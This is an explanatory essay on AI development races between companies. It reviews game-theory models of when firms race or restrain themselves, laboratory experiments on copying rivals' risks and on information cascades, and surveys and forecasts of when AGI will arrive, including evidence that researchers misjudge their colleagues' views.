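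The delay needed to make endless racing self-sustaining can be long. In a second example, the hazard is a constant 1 a year, so a disaster arrives after one year on average if the firms keep racing. That is high enough that two firms who trusted and could see each other would stop immediately. Endless racing becomes self-sustaining only if news of a stop takes more than 15 years on average to arrive. A joint stop is worth ten years of current profits and endless racing only about 1.2, so stopping is worthwhile even if there is only a small chance that the rival notices in time.

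Trust, meaning a firm's confidence that its rival is willing to stop, matters more. Fudenberg and Koh next suppose that each firm thinks its rival may be the kind that never stops, whatever it sees. In their model, with little trust, nobody ever stops and disaster is certain. With moderate trust, either the firms willing to stop do so at once or everybody races forever. With high trust, a firm does better by stopping first, and two willing firms become less likely to race forever as trust grows.

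Faster monitoring can move firms from the moderate zone to the low one before it moves them to the high one. This is because firms can stop in two ways. Both can stop on an agreed date, or one can stop first and hope the other follows. Faster news helps a firm that stops first, because a willing rival follows sooner. But it undermines an agreed date, because each firm is tempted to carry on until it has proof that the other has stopped. That is less tempting when news is slow, since the firm would run a high risk of disaster while it waited.

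In the second example, suppose each firm thinks there is about an 8 per cent chance (odds of 0.09 to 1) that its rival is willing to stop. A firm that stops when its rival never does loses 0.44 years of current profit. Either way of stopping works only if the benefit when the rival is willing, multiplied by the odds that it is willing, exceeds that loss. The table gives this product.

| Average delay before the rival learns of a stop | Stopping on an agreed date instead of waiting for proof | Stopping first instead of racing for ever |
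|---|---|---|
| 2.5 years | 0.45 | 0.15 |
| 1 year | 0.28 | 0.32 |
| 6 months | 0.17 | 0.46 |

With a delay of two and a half years, the firms can only just keep to an agreed date. With a delay of a year, both ways of stopping fail and the race never ends. At six months, a firm does better by stopping first. The outcome changes at average delays of about 2.3 years and 0.56 years. At this level of trust the recovery is weak, because under the paper's bound two willing firms could still race for ever up to 90 per cent of the time. If each firm thought its rival was as likely to be willing as not, the bound would be under 1 per cent.

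In this example, monitoring has its double effect only when each firm puts the chance of a willing rival between about 7 and 12 per cent. Above that range, the firms still have a workable way to stop when news travels faster. Below about 5 per cent, no amount of monitoring is enough. These percentages depend on the example's extreme hazard and are a poor guide to real companies. But the example does suggest that the kind of agreement matters to anyone who wants companies to slow down, because better monitoring could weaken an agreement to stop on a fixed date.

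### What hidden capabilities do to restraint

Real companies can slow down without stopping permanently. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, published two months later, Fudenberg and Koh let two firms choose any speed at any time, including a pause. Safety research advances at a steady pace, slower than the firms' top speed. There is a risk of disaster only while the leading firm's technology is ahead of what safety research can handle.

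The paper compares two patterns of behaviour. In racing, both firms always go at full speed. In pacing, firms that are level advance together at the speed of safety research, and a leader may wait for its rival to catch up. Which pattern can last depends on the hazard. In one of the paper's examples, safety research moves at half the firms' top speed. Of the two patterns, only racing can last if the hazard is below 0.5, and only pacing can last if it is above 1. Between those values, either can last.

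So firms restrain themselves when the technology is dangerous enough to threaten their own profits, and race when the danger is real but smaller. Because they count only their own losses, they may race at a level of risk that everyone else would find unacceptable. Fudenberg and Koh note that restraint would be easier if firms also counted the harm to society.

At a hazard of 0.9, in the middle range, each firm gets 0.40 from pacing and 0.345 from racing, in units based on initial profits. Both prefer pacing, but neither can bring it about alone. In a version of the model where risk builds gradually, a leader that slows down when its rival will race regardless gets 0.340 instead of 0.345, because it loses its lead and gains only a short period of safety.

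Pacing survives in this range because a firm that speeds up can expect its rival to do the same. That threat weakens if new capabilities stay hidden until the firm deploys them, because a cheating firm can then build a lead before anyone responds, and it keeps that lead afterwards. With a constant hazard of 0.9, pacing yields a benefit of 0.40, and cheating yields the following benefits.

| Time for which new capabilities stay hidden | Value of secretly racing |
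|---|---|
| 0 | 0.345 |
| 0.25 | 0.377 |
| 0.61 | 0.400 |
| 1 | 0.410 |

Restraint therefore breaks down once the lag passes about 0.61. The time units in this example don't correspond to months, so the figure can't show whether the six weeks between Anthropic's first internal use of Mythos Preview and its publication of test results were too long. Below a hazard of 0.5, even a very short lag leaves racing more attractive than restraint. At a hazard of 1 or more, restraint can survive any lag, though two firms that expect each other to race may still race.

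The most direct argument in the formal literature for watching rivals closely is that a company has more reason to hold back if it expects to be caught when it doesn't. Leaks could help catch companies that don't hold back, but they are erratic. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that outside evaluators working inside companies, an arrangement some companies offered to accept in 2026, could shorten the delay in detection more reliably.

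### Why the results seem to conflict

In Armstrong's model, teams become more reckless when they can see one another, while in Fudenberg and Koh's *Racing to Ruin*, firms that can see one another find it easier to hold back. The results differ partly because the teams and firms see different things. Armstrong's teams learn who is ahead and by how much, and use this to decide how much safety to sacrifice. The firms in *Racing to Ruin* learn whether a rival has stopped and, if it has, can safely stop too.

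Most capability signals, such as benchmark scores, leaks and hints from staff, show roughly where a company stands but rarely show that it has slowed down. From outside, a company that has paused can look just like one that is working in secret. Researchers who follow these signals may therefore get much of the information that makes a race more dangerous but little that would help to end it.

The chance to respond probably matters more, though. The firms in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* see each other's capability levels, much as Armstrong's teams do, and it helps them. They see the levels repeatedly, so they can work out how fast a rival is moving and punish it for speeding up. In a one-off race, nobody can make a threat or keep a promise. AI companies release new models every few months, which looks more like the repeated case. But if they come to believe the next advance will settle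 the contest for good, their situation becomes a one-off race, and evidence that a rival is close has the effect Armstrong and colleagues feared.

All these models assume that competitors reason correctly and know the odds they face. Researchers have since run experimental races to see what people do. The models also leave out false reports. Firms in them may learn the truth late, but they never wrongly hear that a rival has sped up. Rumours about AI companies are much less reliable than the information firms get in these models.

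### Can a mistaken belief start a race?

Critics of racing often argue that a race can begin because people wrongly think one is already under way. The middle range in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* shows how this could happen. Suppose two firms are pacing, each ready to race if the other does. A false rumour convinces the first that its rival has secretly sped up, so it speeds up. The second sees this and speeds up in response, which gives the first good evidence that its rival is racing. Neither can now easily discover that the original rumour was false. Each firm's prospects have fallen from 0.40 to 0.345, and if the race continues for ever, disaster is certain.

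Beliefs about whether a rival would be willing to stop can also make a race more dangerous, not just beliefs about what it is doing now. In *Racing to Ruin*, two firms that would both be willing to stop can race to disaster because each doubts the other's willingness. Repeating that a competitor will never slow down may therefore help make cooperation impossible, even if the competitor would have slowed down if asked.

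History offers some support. Albert Einstein, who had urged the American government to look into nuclear weapons, later said he would have done nothing for the bomb had he known that Germany would fail to build one. Emery-Xu and colleagues also discuss the "missile gap" of the late 1950s. The Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev claimed his factories were producing missiles like sausages, and the US Air Force estimated that the Soviet Union would have hundreds as early as 1959. The United States quickly built up its own force. By 1961, when it learned the estimates were wrong, it had 40 missiles and the Soviet Union had 4.

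In the journal version of the paper, Trager and colleagues (2024) add that Soviet leaders had hoped their boasts would discourage the Americans from competing. In the paper's model, a competitor that knows it is far behind may give up, as Armstrong's formulas also imply. A competitor that only suspects it is behind has reason to take more risks, so an unproven boast is more likely to provoke a rival than a public demonstration of a large lead is.

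The reply to the critics is that companies and states often have real reasons to race. In Armstrong's model, the most dangerous races are between teams that know they are almost level. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, firms race at low levels of danger even though each knows exactly what the other is doing, because each gains by racing. Correcting a rumour would change nothing in either case. It would help only where both sides prefer restraint and will keep to it as long as the other does. Whether AI companies are in that position depends on how dangerous they think the technology is to themselves, and people inside the companies disagree about that.

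The missile case fits both the criticism and the reply. The United States went from 40 missiles in 1961 to more than 1,000 by 1965, so most of the build-up came after it discovered the mistake. The false estimate may have started the programme or enlarged it. But by 1961 the rivalry with the Soviet Union was probably enough to keep it going, and plans already under way may have been hard to cancel.

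## What controlled experiments show

In a laboratory, researchers can control what each person knows about the others, which nobody can do in a real AI race. This lets them test whether people respond to rivals as sensibly as the formal models assume. Some experiments put people into small races for money, and others test how people use one another's guesses.

### A race for two pounds

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) ran the experiment that most closely matches an AI race, reported in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*. They recruited people online and paired them with strangers. Each player played a company developing a technology. In every round, both players chose at the same time between Safe development, which moved them one step forward, and Unsafe development, which moved them 1.5 steps. They then saw each other's choice, progress and accumulated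 risk. The race lasted at least five rounds. From the fifth round on, each round had a 20 per cent chance of being the last, so races averaged nine rounds.

The player with the most steps won 100 points, worth £2, and tied players split the prize. An Unsafe choice also earned more in the round. Against a Safe rival it earned 2.4 points, compared with 1 for a Safe choice, and against an Unsafe rival it earned 2, compared with 0.6. But a winner who had chosen Unsafe might suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the race. The chance of a setback was the share of rounds in which the winner had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by 10, 60 or 90 per cent, depending on the group. Losers did not face this risk.

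These are a player's expected points for each course of action in a nine-round race, calculated from the rules.

| Choices throughout the race | Maximum risk 10% | Maximum risk 60% | Maximum risk 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both players Safe | 59 | 59 | 59 |
| Safe against an Unsafe rival | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Unsafe against a Safe rival | 109 | 49 | 12 |
| Both players Unsafe | 61 | 27 | 7 |

If a rival always chooses Unsafe, a player earns more by always choosing Unsafe than by always choosing Safe, though only slightly more when the maximum risk is 90 per cent. If the rival always chooses Safe, a single Unsafe choice is enough to win by half a step. Even at the highest risk level, that choice carries only a 10 per cent chance of a setback and raises expected earnings from 59 points to 99. Some risk-taking was therefore sensible under the rules.

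Before collecting data, Fernández Domingos and Han registered their main predictions. They expected players to choose Safe more often when the maximum risk was 90 per cent than when it was 60. They also expected a player's general appetite for risk, measured by a choice between gambles, to predict how that player raced. The data supported neither prediction. Players chose Unsafe about 56 per cent of the time in both risk groups.

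The players were indifferent to a large difference in risk. If two players each chose Unsafe in five of nine rounds and tied, each would have a 33 per cent chance of losing everything in one group and a 50 per cent chance in the other. The experiment can't show that competition caused this indifference, because every player had a rival. Players may have watched the rival and forgotten the danger, as critics of racing worry people will, or they may simply have paid little attention to the risk formula.

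The researchers later added the group with a maximum risk of 10 per cent, which chose Unsafe more often, 64 per cent of the time. The comparison is weaker than it looks because the groups took part at different times and were made up of different people. South Africans made up 69 per cent of the group with a 10 per cent maximum risk, but 23 per cent of the group with a 60 per cent maximum. After the analysis allowed for nationality, recent moves and other differences, the remaining gap could be due to chance.

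### Copying a rival's risks

The paper's headline findings come from exploratory analyses, which the researchers ran because their predictions had failed. A new experiment is needed to confirm them, since anyone who looks at enough patterns will find some that arose by chance. The main analyses covered 2,888 decisions by 338 players.

The strongest predictor of an Unsafe choice was the opponent's Unsafe choice in the previous round, which multiplied the odds by about 1.8 in the fullest analysis (a coefficient of 0.607). A player with a 50 per cent chance of choosing Unsafe after the opponent chose Safe would have about a 65 per cent chance after the opponent chose Unsafe. This estimate is for players who had just chosen Safe themselves and were in an average position in the race.

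The figure of 1.8 is not settled, because the size of the effect depends on the method. In the preregistered type of analysis, which allows for lasting differences between pairs, the odds rose by a factor of only 1.3. If there were no real effect, chance would produce a result at least that large about 6 per cent of the time. The lower figure may understate the copying, because players' early influence on each other may have caused some of the differences between pairs.

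The evidence that falling behind makes people reckless is weaker than the paper's title suggests. In one version of the analysis, each extra step a player was ahead cut the odds of choosing Unsafe by about a quarter, a barely statistically significant result. When the researchers left out the player's first-round choice, the effect shrank and could easily have been chance. These results apply only to rounds right after both players chose Safe. Among players who had just chosen Unsafe, those who were ahead were, if anything, slightly more likely to choose it again.

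The rules may also explain part of the effect, because losers could not suffer a setback. A player who had fallen hopelessly behind could choose Unsafe and earn more points without risk, whereas an AI company in last place can still cause an accident.

The experiment moderately supports the idea that people cut corners when they see a rival doing so. It gives much less support to the claim that they feel more pressure than the facts warrant, because matching an Unsafe rival was often worthwhile. Fernández Domingos and Han suggest that transparency, monitoring and credible commitments could reduce the pressure to match a rival's risks. Their players could already see each other's every move but still chose Unsafe more than half the time, so openness alone is unlikely to be enough. The players could not make binding promises, so a version of the experiment that allowed such promises would be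 a useful test.

### People often trust themselves too much

*Information Cascades in the Laboratory* (Anderson and Holt, 1997) reports the classic test of the theory of information cascades. The experimenters chose one of two urns without revealing which. Each person in turn privately saw a draw from it, then publicly guessed which urn it was, and earned money for a correct guess. When the first guesses agreed, it made sense for later people to follow them whatever their own draws showed, and in most such rounds they did.

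*Information Cascades* (Hung and Plott, 2001) repeated the experiment and added versions with different rewards, including one that paid people for agreeing with the others. It also found substantial cascades. The basic effect is therefore real, and it can occur without anyone being foolish or eager to please.

A later paper, *Do We Follow Others When We Should?* (Weizsäcker, 2010), pooled 13 experiments of this kind and checked when following the others would have paid. The average player abandoned a private clue only when the odds against it were worse than 2 to 1, whereas a perfectly rational player would have done so as soon as the clue was more likely to be wrong than right. When following others was the better choice, most players stuck with their own clue and lost money.

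Ziegelmeyer, March and Krügel (2012), in a comment also titled *Do We Follow Others when We Should?*, objected that Weizsäcker had estimated how reliable the clues were from how often they proved right in the data, although the players knew the true figures. Using the true figures and a slightly different collection of 30,683 decisions, they found that people followed others 60 per cent of the time when doing so was best, compared with 44 per cent in Weizsäcker's analysis. The average player gave up a private clue once it had about a 61 per cent chance of being wrong, rather than Weizsäcker's 68 per cent.

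So the bias is smaller than it first seemed, but it remained after the correction. When their own clue was the better guide, people followed it 92 per cent of the time. They mostly erred by failing to follow others, which counts against the simple view that people naturally follow the crowd.

This bias could have delayed the cascade among the research leads in the earlier example. The third lead's failed trial had a 57 per cent chance of being wrong, but the average player in these experiments would have trusted it anyway, on either estimate of the bias. A longer run of switches could still persuade such people to switch.

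But everyone in these experiments had a clue of their own. An AI researcher who can try out a published method is in a similar position. A researcher who hears about a secret model inside another company usually has no private evidence to stick to, so the experiments offer little reassurance about rumours of that kind.

People may also trust their own evidence less when it is weak. Deng and Rangel (2025), in *When to drop an important piece of information?*, put 90 people into groups of 15 and asked them to predict "sun" or "rain" from a cloud of coloured dots. In each round, eight members of a group saw 54 of 100 dots in the correct colour, and the other seven saw 46. Each person also watched the live choices of four neighbours. People gave one neighbour's choice about as much weight as their own dots, and a single dissenting neighbour was enough to make them overrule what they had seen.

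In some rounds, the experimenters gave a conclusive answer partway through to one person who was wrong. The whole group then finished more accurate than groups without this help, whether the answer arrived after two seconds or five. This suggests that one well-informed person can correct many others. But the participants knew that somebody would receive the answer, so they had reason to watch for sudden changes of mind. The work is at an early stage, and the researchers were still analysing the data.

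### Agreement without a better answer

Questions about AI often call for a number, such as the year a system will reach some level of ability. In *How social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowd effect*, Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues (2011) studied how numerical guesses change when people see one another's answers. They divided 144 students in Zurich into 12 groups of 12. The students answered six questions about Swiss geography and crime, such as the number of murders in 2006, and gave five successive answers to each. For two questions they saw none of the others' guesses, for two they saw the group's average after each round, and for two they saw everyone's guesses. They earned money for accuracy but not for agreeing.

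When students could see other people's guesses, their answers moved much closer together, but the group's central estimate did not become significantly more accurate. The true answer often fell near the edge of the range of guesses or outside it, so an outsider consulting the group would have found people agreeing on a wrong number. The students also became more confident than those who had not seen others' guesses.

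This is the best experimental support for the claim that watching others distorts judgement. The students agreed more closely than their knowledge justified, although nobody had lied to them or pressured them. But the results also give a reason to look at other people's answers.

The average squared error of individual guesses equals the squared error of the group's average plus the variance, which measures how spread out the guesses are. Suppose the truth is 100 and two people guess 60 and 120. Their average is 90, so the group's squared error is 100. The variance is 900, which makes the average individual squared error 1,000. If they see each other's guesses and move to 85 and 95, the average is still 90 and the group's squared error is still 100. The truth now lies outside the range of their guesses, so the guesses are a worse guide to the uncertainty. But each person's answer is much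 better, because the variance has fallen to 25 and the average individual squared error to 125.

Lorenz and colleagues also found that the students' answers moved much closer together without the group's error rising. The typical student must therefore have become more accurate, so some of the extra confidence was probably deserved. The convergence mainly harms anyone who counts the 12 matching answers as 12 independent opinions.

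The group's error even fell slightly, as Lorenz and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote. This was because of the kind of question they asked. On the murder question, the correct answer was 198 and a typical student guessed about 170, but a few enormous guesses pulled the average up to 838. Students who saw a high average raised their estimates, which usually moved them closer to the truth. With different questions, the same influence could have made their estimates worse.

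In other experiments, people's estimates improved after they saw other people's answers. *Impact of sharing full versus averaged social information on social influence* (Jayles, Sire and Kurvers, 2021) found similar improvements whether people saw all the others' answers or only the average. In *Modelling Influence and Opinion Evolution in Online Collective Behaviour*, people in groups of six guessed proportions, with errors measured on a scale of 0 to 100. The median error fell from 11.9 to 10.0 after they first saw the others' answers, and then to 9.8.

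In *The distribution of initial estimates moderates the effect of social influence*, Almaatouq, Rahimian and colleagues (2022) reanalysed four experiments, with 2,885 participants and 54 estimation tasks, to try to explain why the results conflict. When a few first guesses were far too high, groups tended to do better if some members had more influence than others, because a plain average gives those guesses too much weight. Groups did better with equal influence when the first guesses were spread more evenly.

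So listening closely to a few prominent people, as AI researchers do, is not harmful in itself. But in the model that Almaatouq and colleagues use, every group member is equally likely to become the influential one. In AI, many influential people work for the companies they hint about. If they tend to err in the same direction, giving them more weight will make the group's estimate worse.

*Crowd control*, an experiment on estimating large quantities, found that people gave others' estimates more weight when these were higher than their own. This helped, because people tend to underestimate large quantities. If AI researchers treated claims about progress in the same way, a report of a huge advance would influence them more than a report of a small one. That would correct their errors if they usually underestimate progress and add to them if they don't. Applying the result to AI researchers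 is a guess, though, because *Crowd control* warns that the effect may depend on the experiment's set-up.

### From the laboratory to AI companies

An experiment can separate cause from coincidence, but only for what the researchers deliberately vary. Lorenz and colleagues varied what people saw of others' answers and randomized the order of the questions and conditions, so they can say that seeing the answers caused the convergence and the extra confidence. Fernández Domingos and Han varied only the maximum risk. A player who chose Unsafe after an opponent did might have been reacting to that move or to something earlier in the race, and the researchers warn against reading their results as cause and effect.

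None of the experiments above compared players who could see a rival's progress with players who couldn't, under the same rules and prizes. That comparison would test more directly whether watching makes races dangerous, because any difference in Unsafe choices would come from the information. It could also test the prediction in Armstrong's model that openness is most dangerous when two competitors are nearly level.

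The people in these studies were mostly students or online volunteers, and probably few knew much about AI. Those in the race experiment were paid £2 for about 20 minutes' work and could earn up to £5 more. AI researchers have far more to lose and far more time to think, which might make them more careful. They also have careers, friendships and large sums of money tied to the outcome, which could just as easily make them more anxious about falling behind. We can't tell from these experiments which effect is stronger.

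People in the experiments also had unusually good information. A computer showed them each rival's move correctly and at once, and in the urn experiments they knew how reliable a clue was. They didn't have to decide whether a screenshot was forged or an employee was boasting. If people misjudge one another's signals even under these conditions, better information won't completely solve the problem. But the experiments provide almost no evidence about how people react to false reports of a rival's progress.

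Participants in these experiments also didn't have to repeat a message in their own words. Rumours about AI companies often pass through several people, any of whom can drop a "maybe" or turn one test result into a general breakthrough. An experiment that shows everyone the original choices or numbers leaves out this source of error, so it may underestimate how far a group's beliefs can drift from the first report.

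## What surveys, forecasts and interviews show

The most useful surveys ask AI researchers for their own opinions and for their guesses about other researchers' opinions. Comparing the two shows whether people who watch their field know what their colleagues think.

### Guessing what colleagues believe

Michael, Holtzman and colleagues (2022) ran such a survey in May and June 2022 for *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?* NLP, or natural language processing, is the branch of AI that deals with human language. They analysed answers from 327 people who had each co-authored at least two papers at the field's main venues in the previous three years, about 5 per cent of those who qualified. Respondents said whether they agreed with a statement, then guessed what percentage of their colleagues would agree, choosing one of five bands from 0–20 to 80–100.

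Respondents misjudged their colleagues' views most on scaling, the policy of improving AI by giving existing methods more computing power and data. They guessed on average that 47 per cent of their colleagues would agree that scaling could solve practically any important problem in the field, given the resources that might exist this century, but only 17 per cent did.

| Statement | Agreed | Average guess |
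|---|---|---|
| Scaling could solve practically any important problem | 17% | 47% |
| Ethical problems mostly come down to data quality and accuracy | 25% | 47% |
| Research on explainable models is mostly on the wrong track | 50% | 36% |
| A model trained only on text could understand language in some sense | 51% | 49% |
| The field focuses too much on scale | 72% | 58% |
| The field should draw more on other disciplines | 82% | 53% |
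| The field focuses too much on benchmarks | 88% | 65% |

Some of these gaps would appear even if nobody had a distorted picture of the field, because people with no idea what their colleagues think tend to guess near 50, which pulls the average towards the middle. But that can't explain much of the result on scaling. If half the respondents had known the right band and the other half had guessed 50, the average would have been about 30. It also can't explain why respondents underestimated support for rival approaches. Half of them thought that some important problems would require explicit representations of linguistic structure, yet the average guess was at least 12 points lower. Respondents believed their colleagues were keener on scaling than those colleagues actually were.

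Respondents' confidence did not predict their accuracy. The 5 per cent who were completely confident in their guesses missed by 20.9 points on average, while those who were slightly confident missed by 18.5.

Michael and colleagues suspect that public discussion gave a misleading impression of opinion in the field. Three-quarters of the respondents followed or posted on Twitter, where a few enthusiasts can be very visible. But many of them also found the survey there, so the sample may over-represent the people most exposed to that impression. Americans made up 58 per cent of the sample but 35 per cent of the field's professional association. Only 22 per cent of respondents worked in industry, where scaling may have been more popular.

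Respondents judged their colleagues' opinions much more accurately on some other disputes. They were almost evenly split on whether artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI with general human ability, should be a priority for the field, and they knew it. The biggest errors concerned the approach that large companies were promoting most heavily.

The survey closed five months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. A researcher who had followed the supposed majority view in 2022 would have bet on scaling, and larger models did go on to handle many language tasks. Companies also added new training methods, so the survey's statement about scaling is still open to argument. But people can misjudge what their colleagues believe and still predict the technology's direction better than those colleagues do.

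### Do researchers still misjudge their peers?

A later survey found a similar error about timelines, meaning forecasts of when AI will reach a given level. In 2024 the company AE Studio surveyed about 125 alignment researchers, who study how to make AI systems do what people intend. AE Studio's *Key takeaways from our EA and alignment research surveys* reported that most did not expect AGI within five years but wrongly believed that their peers generally did.

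AE Studio's survey is some of the best direct evidence that researchers overestimate how much urgency their peers feel. An alignment researcher who moved their forecast towards what they thought the field believed would have moved it towards an earlier date than the field really held. However, AE Studio recruited respondents by posting on two online forums, and forum regulars may have a different picture of the field from people who rarely visit. The respondents were also very accurate about which research directions their peers thought promising, so they weren't generally ignorant of one another's views.

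*Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 582 AI researchers about when an AI system would have experiences of its own, such as pleasure or pain. Some respondents gave the probability that this would happen by certain dates, and others gave the dates by which it would reach certain probabilities. The researchers tended to think that their peers expected it sooner than they did, but those asked for dates guessed their peers' answers accurately. Machine experience is also a different subject from capability, which researchers can at least test.

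In all three surveys, people overestimated how bullish their colleagues were on at least some questions. Perhaps those who expect rapid progress talk about it more, or others repeat their views more often. None of the surveys shows that people changed their own forecasts as a result.

Doubts about scaling were still common in 2025. The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) surveyed 475 people, and TechSpot reported that 76 per cent thought that adding computing power and data to current approaches was unlikely to produce AGI. About two-thirds of respondents were academics, according to The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI*. The 2022 survey asked a different question, so the two figures can't show a trend, but they do suggest that company announcements are a misleading guide to researchers' opinions.

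### Where timelines come from

People can also know exactly what their colleagues think and still give those opinions too much weight. Sam Clarke raised this problem in a 2022 post, *When reporting AI timelines, be clear who you're deferring to*, on a forum for effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. He noticed that far more people offered dates for advanced AI than had studied the question. He suspected that they treated one another's dates as independent when all their ideas came from perhaps ten people, and so counted the same opinions more than once.

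Clarke asked people to say whose view they were adopting instead of just giving a year. He also announced a survey on deference, which means adopting a belief because someone you trust holds it, and 91 forum users answered. They ranked the three people they deferred to most on AI timelines.

Two answers, the respondents themselves and Ajeya Cotra, were at least twice as common as any other. Cotra had written a well-known report that estimated how much computing power advanced AI would need. Daniel Kokotajlo, Paul Christiano, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Holden Karnofsky came next, well ahead of everyone else. The organisers judged that Cotra, Christiano and Karnofsky relied on similar assumptions or arguments, so someone who consulted all three would have had less independent evidence than it seemed.

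So Clarke was at least partly right about the concentration. But the survey attracted people who had just read about deference, and some may have claimed to think for themselves because their community admires independent thinking. Others may have named someone who was also relying on Cotra. The respondents were forum users, so the results are also weak evidence about researchers at AI companies.

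It can be hard to tell whether someone is deferring. A person who accepts a good argument on its merits is not, but one reader of Clarke's post warned that people may think a technical argument has convinced them when they are really trusting the speaker. They also hear the arguments the speaker chose to give, and may never hear the ones on the other side.

Another reader described a case from 2018. More than a dozen people had told him that AI was about to reach a certain level, but almost none could explain why. They said that smart people they trusted believed it. He asked a couple of them where those people had got the idea, and they named Demis Hassabis of DeepMind. The dozen or more opinions were therefore roughly as much evidence as one person's, but that person could see inside a leading laboratory, and the forecast came true about a year later.

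### Did copying make people too calm?

Kokotajlo, one of the people respondents named most often, thinks cascades have mostly made timelines in his community too long. He argued this in an online exchange with a critic, who worried that people were presenting early dates as a consensus without publishing good reasons for them. Kokotajlo agreed with the critic that cascades were a serious problem.

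He offered two pieces of evidence and called both weak. He had asked readers of one of his posts for the date their own reasoning suggested and the date they believed after considering other people's views. The dates from their own reasoning were noticeably earlier. He also said that people who expected advanced AI within 15 years often kept quiet in public or were vague about their reasons. Some thought the reasons were dangerous to spread, and the wider public tended to regard early dates as crazy.

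The poll shows that deference moved those readers' dates later, but not that it made the dates less accurate. As the critic pointed out, surveys of machine-learning experts gave later dates at the time. Giving experts some weight can be sensible, but it would have been a mistake here if they were copying one another or had no special skill at forecasting AI. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the methods, notes that experts have no track record on AGI, so nobody can say how well calibrated they are.

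Kokotajlo's point about silence also fits poorly with AE Studio's survey. If people with early dates kept quiet, their colleagues should have underestimated how many of them there were, but in 2024 alignment researchers overestimated the number. Early dates may have become easier to admit after ChatGPT. People may also have spoken freely among fellow researchers while staying quiet in public.

A more recent forecaster described both effects in a comment on *Broad Timelines*, an essay by the philosopher Toby Ord. He gives a 50 per cent chance that AI research will be fully automated within five years. He usually states a view close to his own reasoning to avoid feeding a cascade. When he takes other people's opinions into account, his median date moves later, but he also puts more weight on AI arriving very soon.

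### How forecasts have moved

Forecasts still differ very widely. If watching one another had alarmed the whole field, they should have clustered around an early date.

| Forecasters | What they forecast | Middle date |
|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, 2023 | Human-level machine intelligence | 2047 |
| Forecasting Research Institute's experts, spring 2026 | AGI, if it arrives before 2100 | 2050 |
| Metaculus, July 2026 | First general AI system | October 2032 |
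| Daniel Kokotajlo | AI that transforms the world | about 2031 |

The 2023 figure comes from a large survey by the research group AI Impacts, which defined human-level machine intelligence as machines that do every task better and more cheaply than people. Metaculus is a website where anyone can enter a forecast. The Forecasting Research Institute runs a standing panel, and its first report, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), set out to map opinion among computer scientists, economists, technologists and the public.

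These groups answered different questions. The Institute's *Experts and superforecasters update their AI timelines* (2026) counts AI as AGI only if it beats a very good professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. The experts gave an 80 per cent chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI existed, and their median date of 2050 assumes that this happens. Someone who held both median views would therefore put the chance of AGI by 2050 at only 40 per cent. Superforecasters, people with an excellent forecasting record on other questions, gave a date of 2047.

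A single date also leaves out how uncertain forecasters are. *Experts' AI timelines are longer than you have been told*, a reanalysis of the AI Impacts surveys, found that the typical expert gave full automation a 20 per cent chance by 2048 and an 80 per cent chance by 2103. Even Kokotajlo, who is known for early dates, has a wide range. A comment on *Broad Timelines* gives his range for superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, as 2027 to 2195, with a 10 per cent chance that it comes sooner and the same chance that it comes later.

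Short and long AI timelines have moved closer together. Kokotajlo led the team behind *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario in which AI overtakes humans within a few years. According to one of his co-authors, his middle date was 2027 when they began writing, 2028 when they published in 2025, and later about 2031. The date in the AI Impacts survey moved the other way, from 2060 in 2022 to 2047 in 2023. Ord says that a "long" timeline used to mean 30 years or more and now often means 10 to 20.

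This is hard to explain as one cascade through the whole field. If Kokotajlo had simply been caught up in the excitement, he would not have moved his date later while many others were moving theirs earlier. But members of smaller groups could still be copying one another, as Clarke feared, with one group settling on 2030 and another on 2050.

Some of the dates may also reflect moving-horizon bias, which the 2026 review describes as forecasters' tendency to put AGI about 15 to 25 years away no matter when they are asked. The AI Impacts respondents in 2023 and the Institute's experts in 2026 both gave a date 24 years ahead. That may be a coincidence, since the panels and definitions were different, and the evidence for the bias comes from a small set of old predictions. But if the bias is real, people who give late dates are not responding properly to the evidence either.

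### Whose forecasts have done better?

The Forecasting Research Institute said in 2026 that recent benchmark results suggest its median expert substantially underestimates progress. This is the most serious problem for the claim that watching rivals inflates urgency.

People who expected human-level AI sooner did better in one forecasting exercise. Before 2025 began, volunteers forecast that year's AI progress. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* described them, with some simplification, as junior AI professionals who expected human-level AI by 2040 and thought the consequences might be horrible. Their median forecast was mostly right on tests related to AI research.

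The forecasters did less well on other questions. AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reported that they underestimated the growth of AI companies' revenue and overestimated how much the public would care about AI. The second mistake is what one would expect from people who spend their days reading about AI and forget that most others don't. The first goes the other way, even though the group was rather alarmed about AI.

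A good forecast for one year doesn't prove that human-level AI will arrive by 2040, because a model can improve on tests every year and still lack something that nobody has thought to test. The Institute's experts could therefore be too pessimistic about benchmarks but right about AGI. The two groups weren't given the same questions under the same conditions, so their results can't show that following signals closely makes people better forecasters, but they don't support the idea that it makes them worse either.

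In *Forecasting AI 2025 Update*, Carlini compared his readers' predictions with what had happened and found that the readers were overconfident on every question. He saw this both in people who expected AI to take everyone's job and in people who thought it was a passing fad. Someone who follows only one camp's signals could easily end up holding either view.

Together, the forecasts make it unlikely that watching one another leads researchers as a whole to expect AGI too soon, though it may still do so in particular groups. The forecasts also don't measure the pressure a researcher feels at work, because a person can expect AGI in 2050 and still work every weekend to beat a rival's next model.

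### What an early date does to people's plans

A person can have good reason to hurry even if AGI will probably take a long time. Ord used Kokotajlo's forecast to show how the probability is spread. The forecast gives a 28 per cent chance of transformative AI during the current American presidential term, 35 per cent in the next, 13 per cent in the one after that and 24 per cent in later terms. Someone who needs to prepare before it arrives can't safely ignore a 28 per cent chance, although on these figures it is much more likely that they have until at least 2029.

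Ord recommends planning for the whole range. A book with a one-in-five chance of coming out too late, for example, still has four-fifths of its expected value. He thinks people should still write books, start organisations and do basic research, all of which can be well worth doing if AI takes longer. One reader said the talk the essay was based on might have sped up a major life decision.

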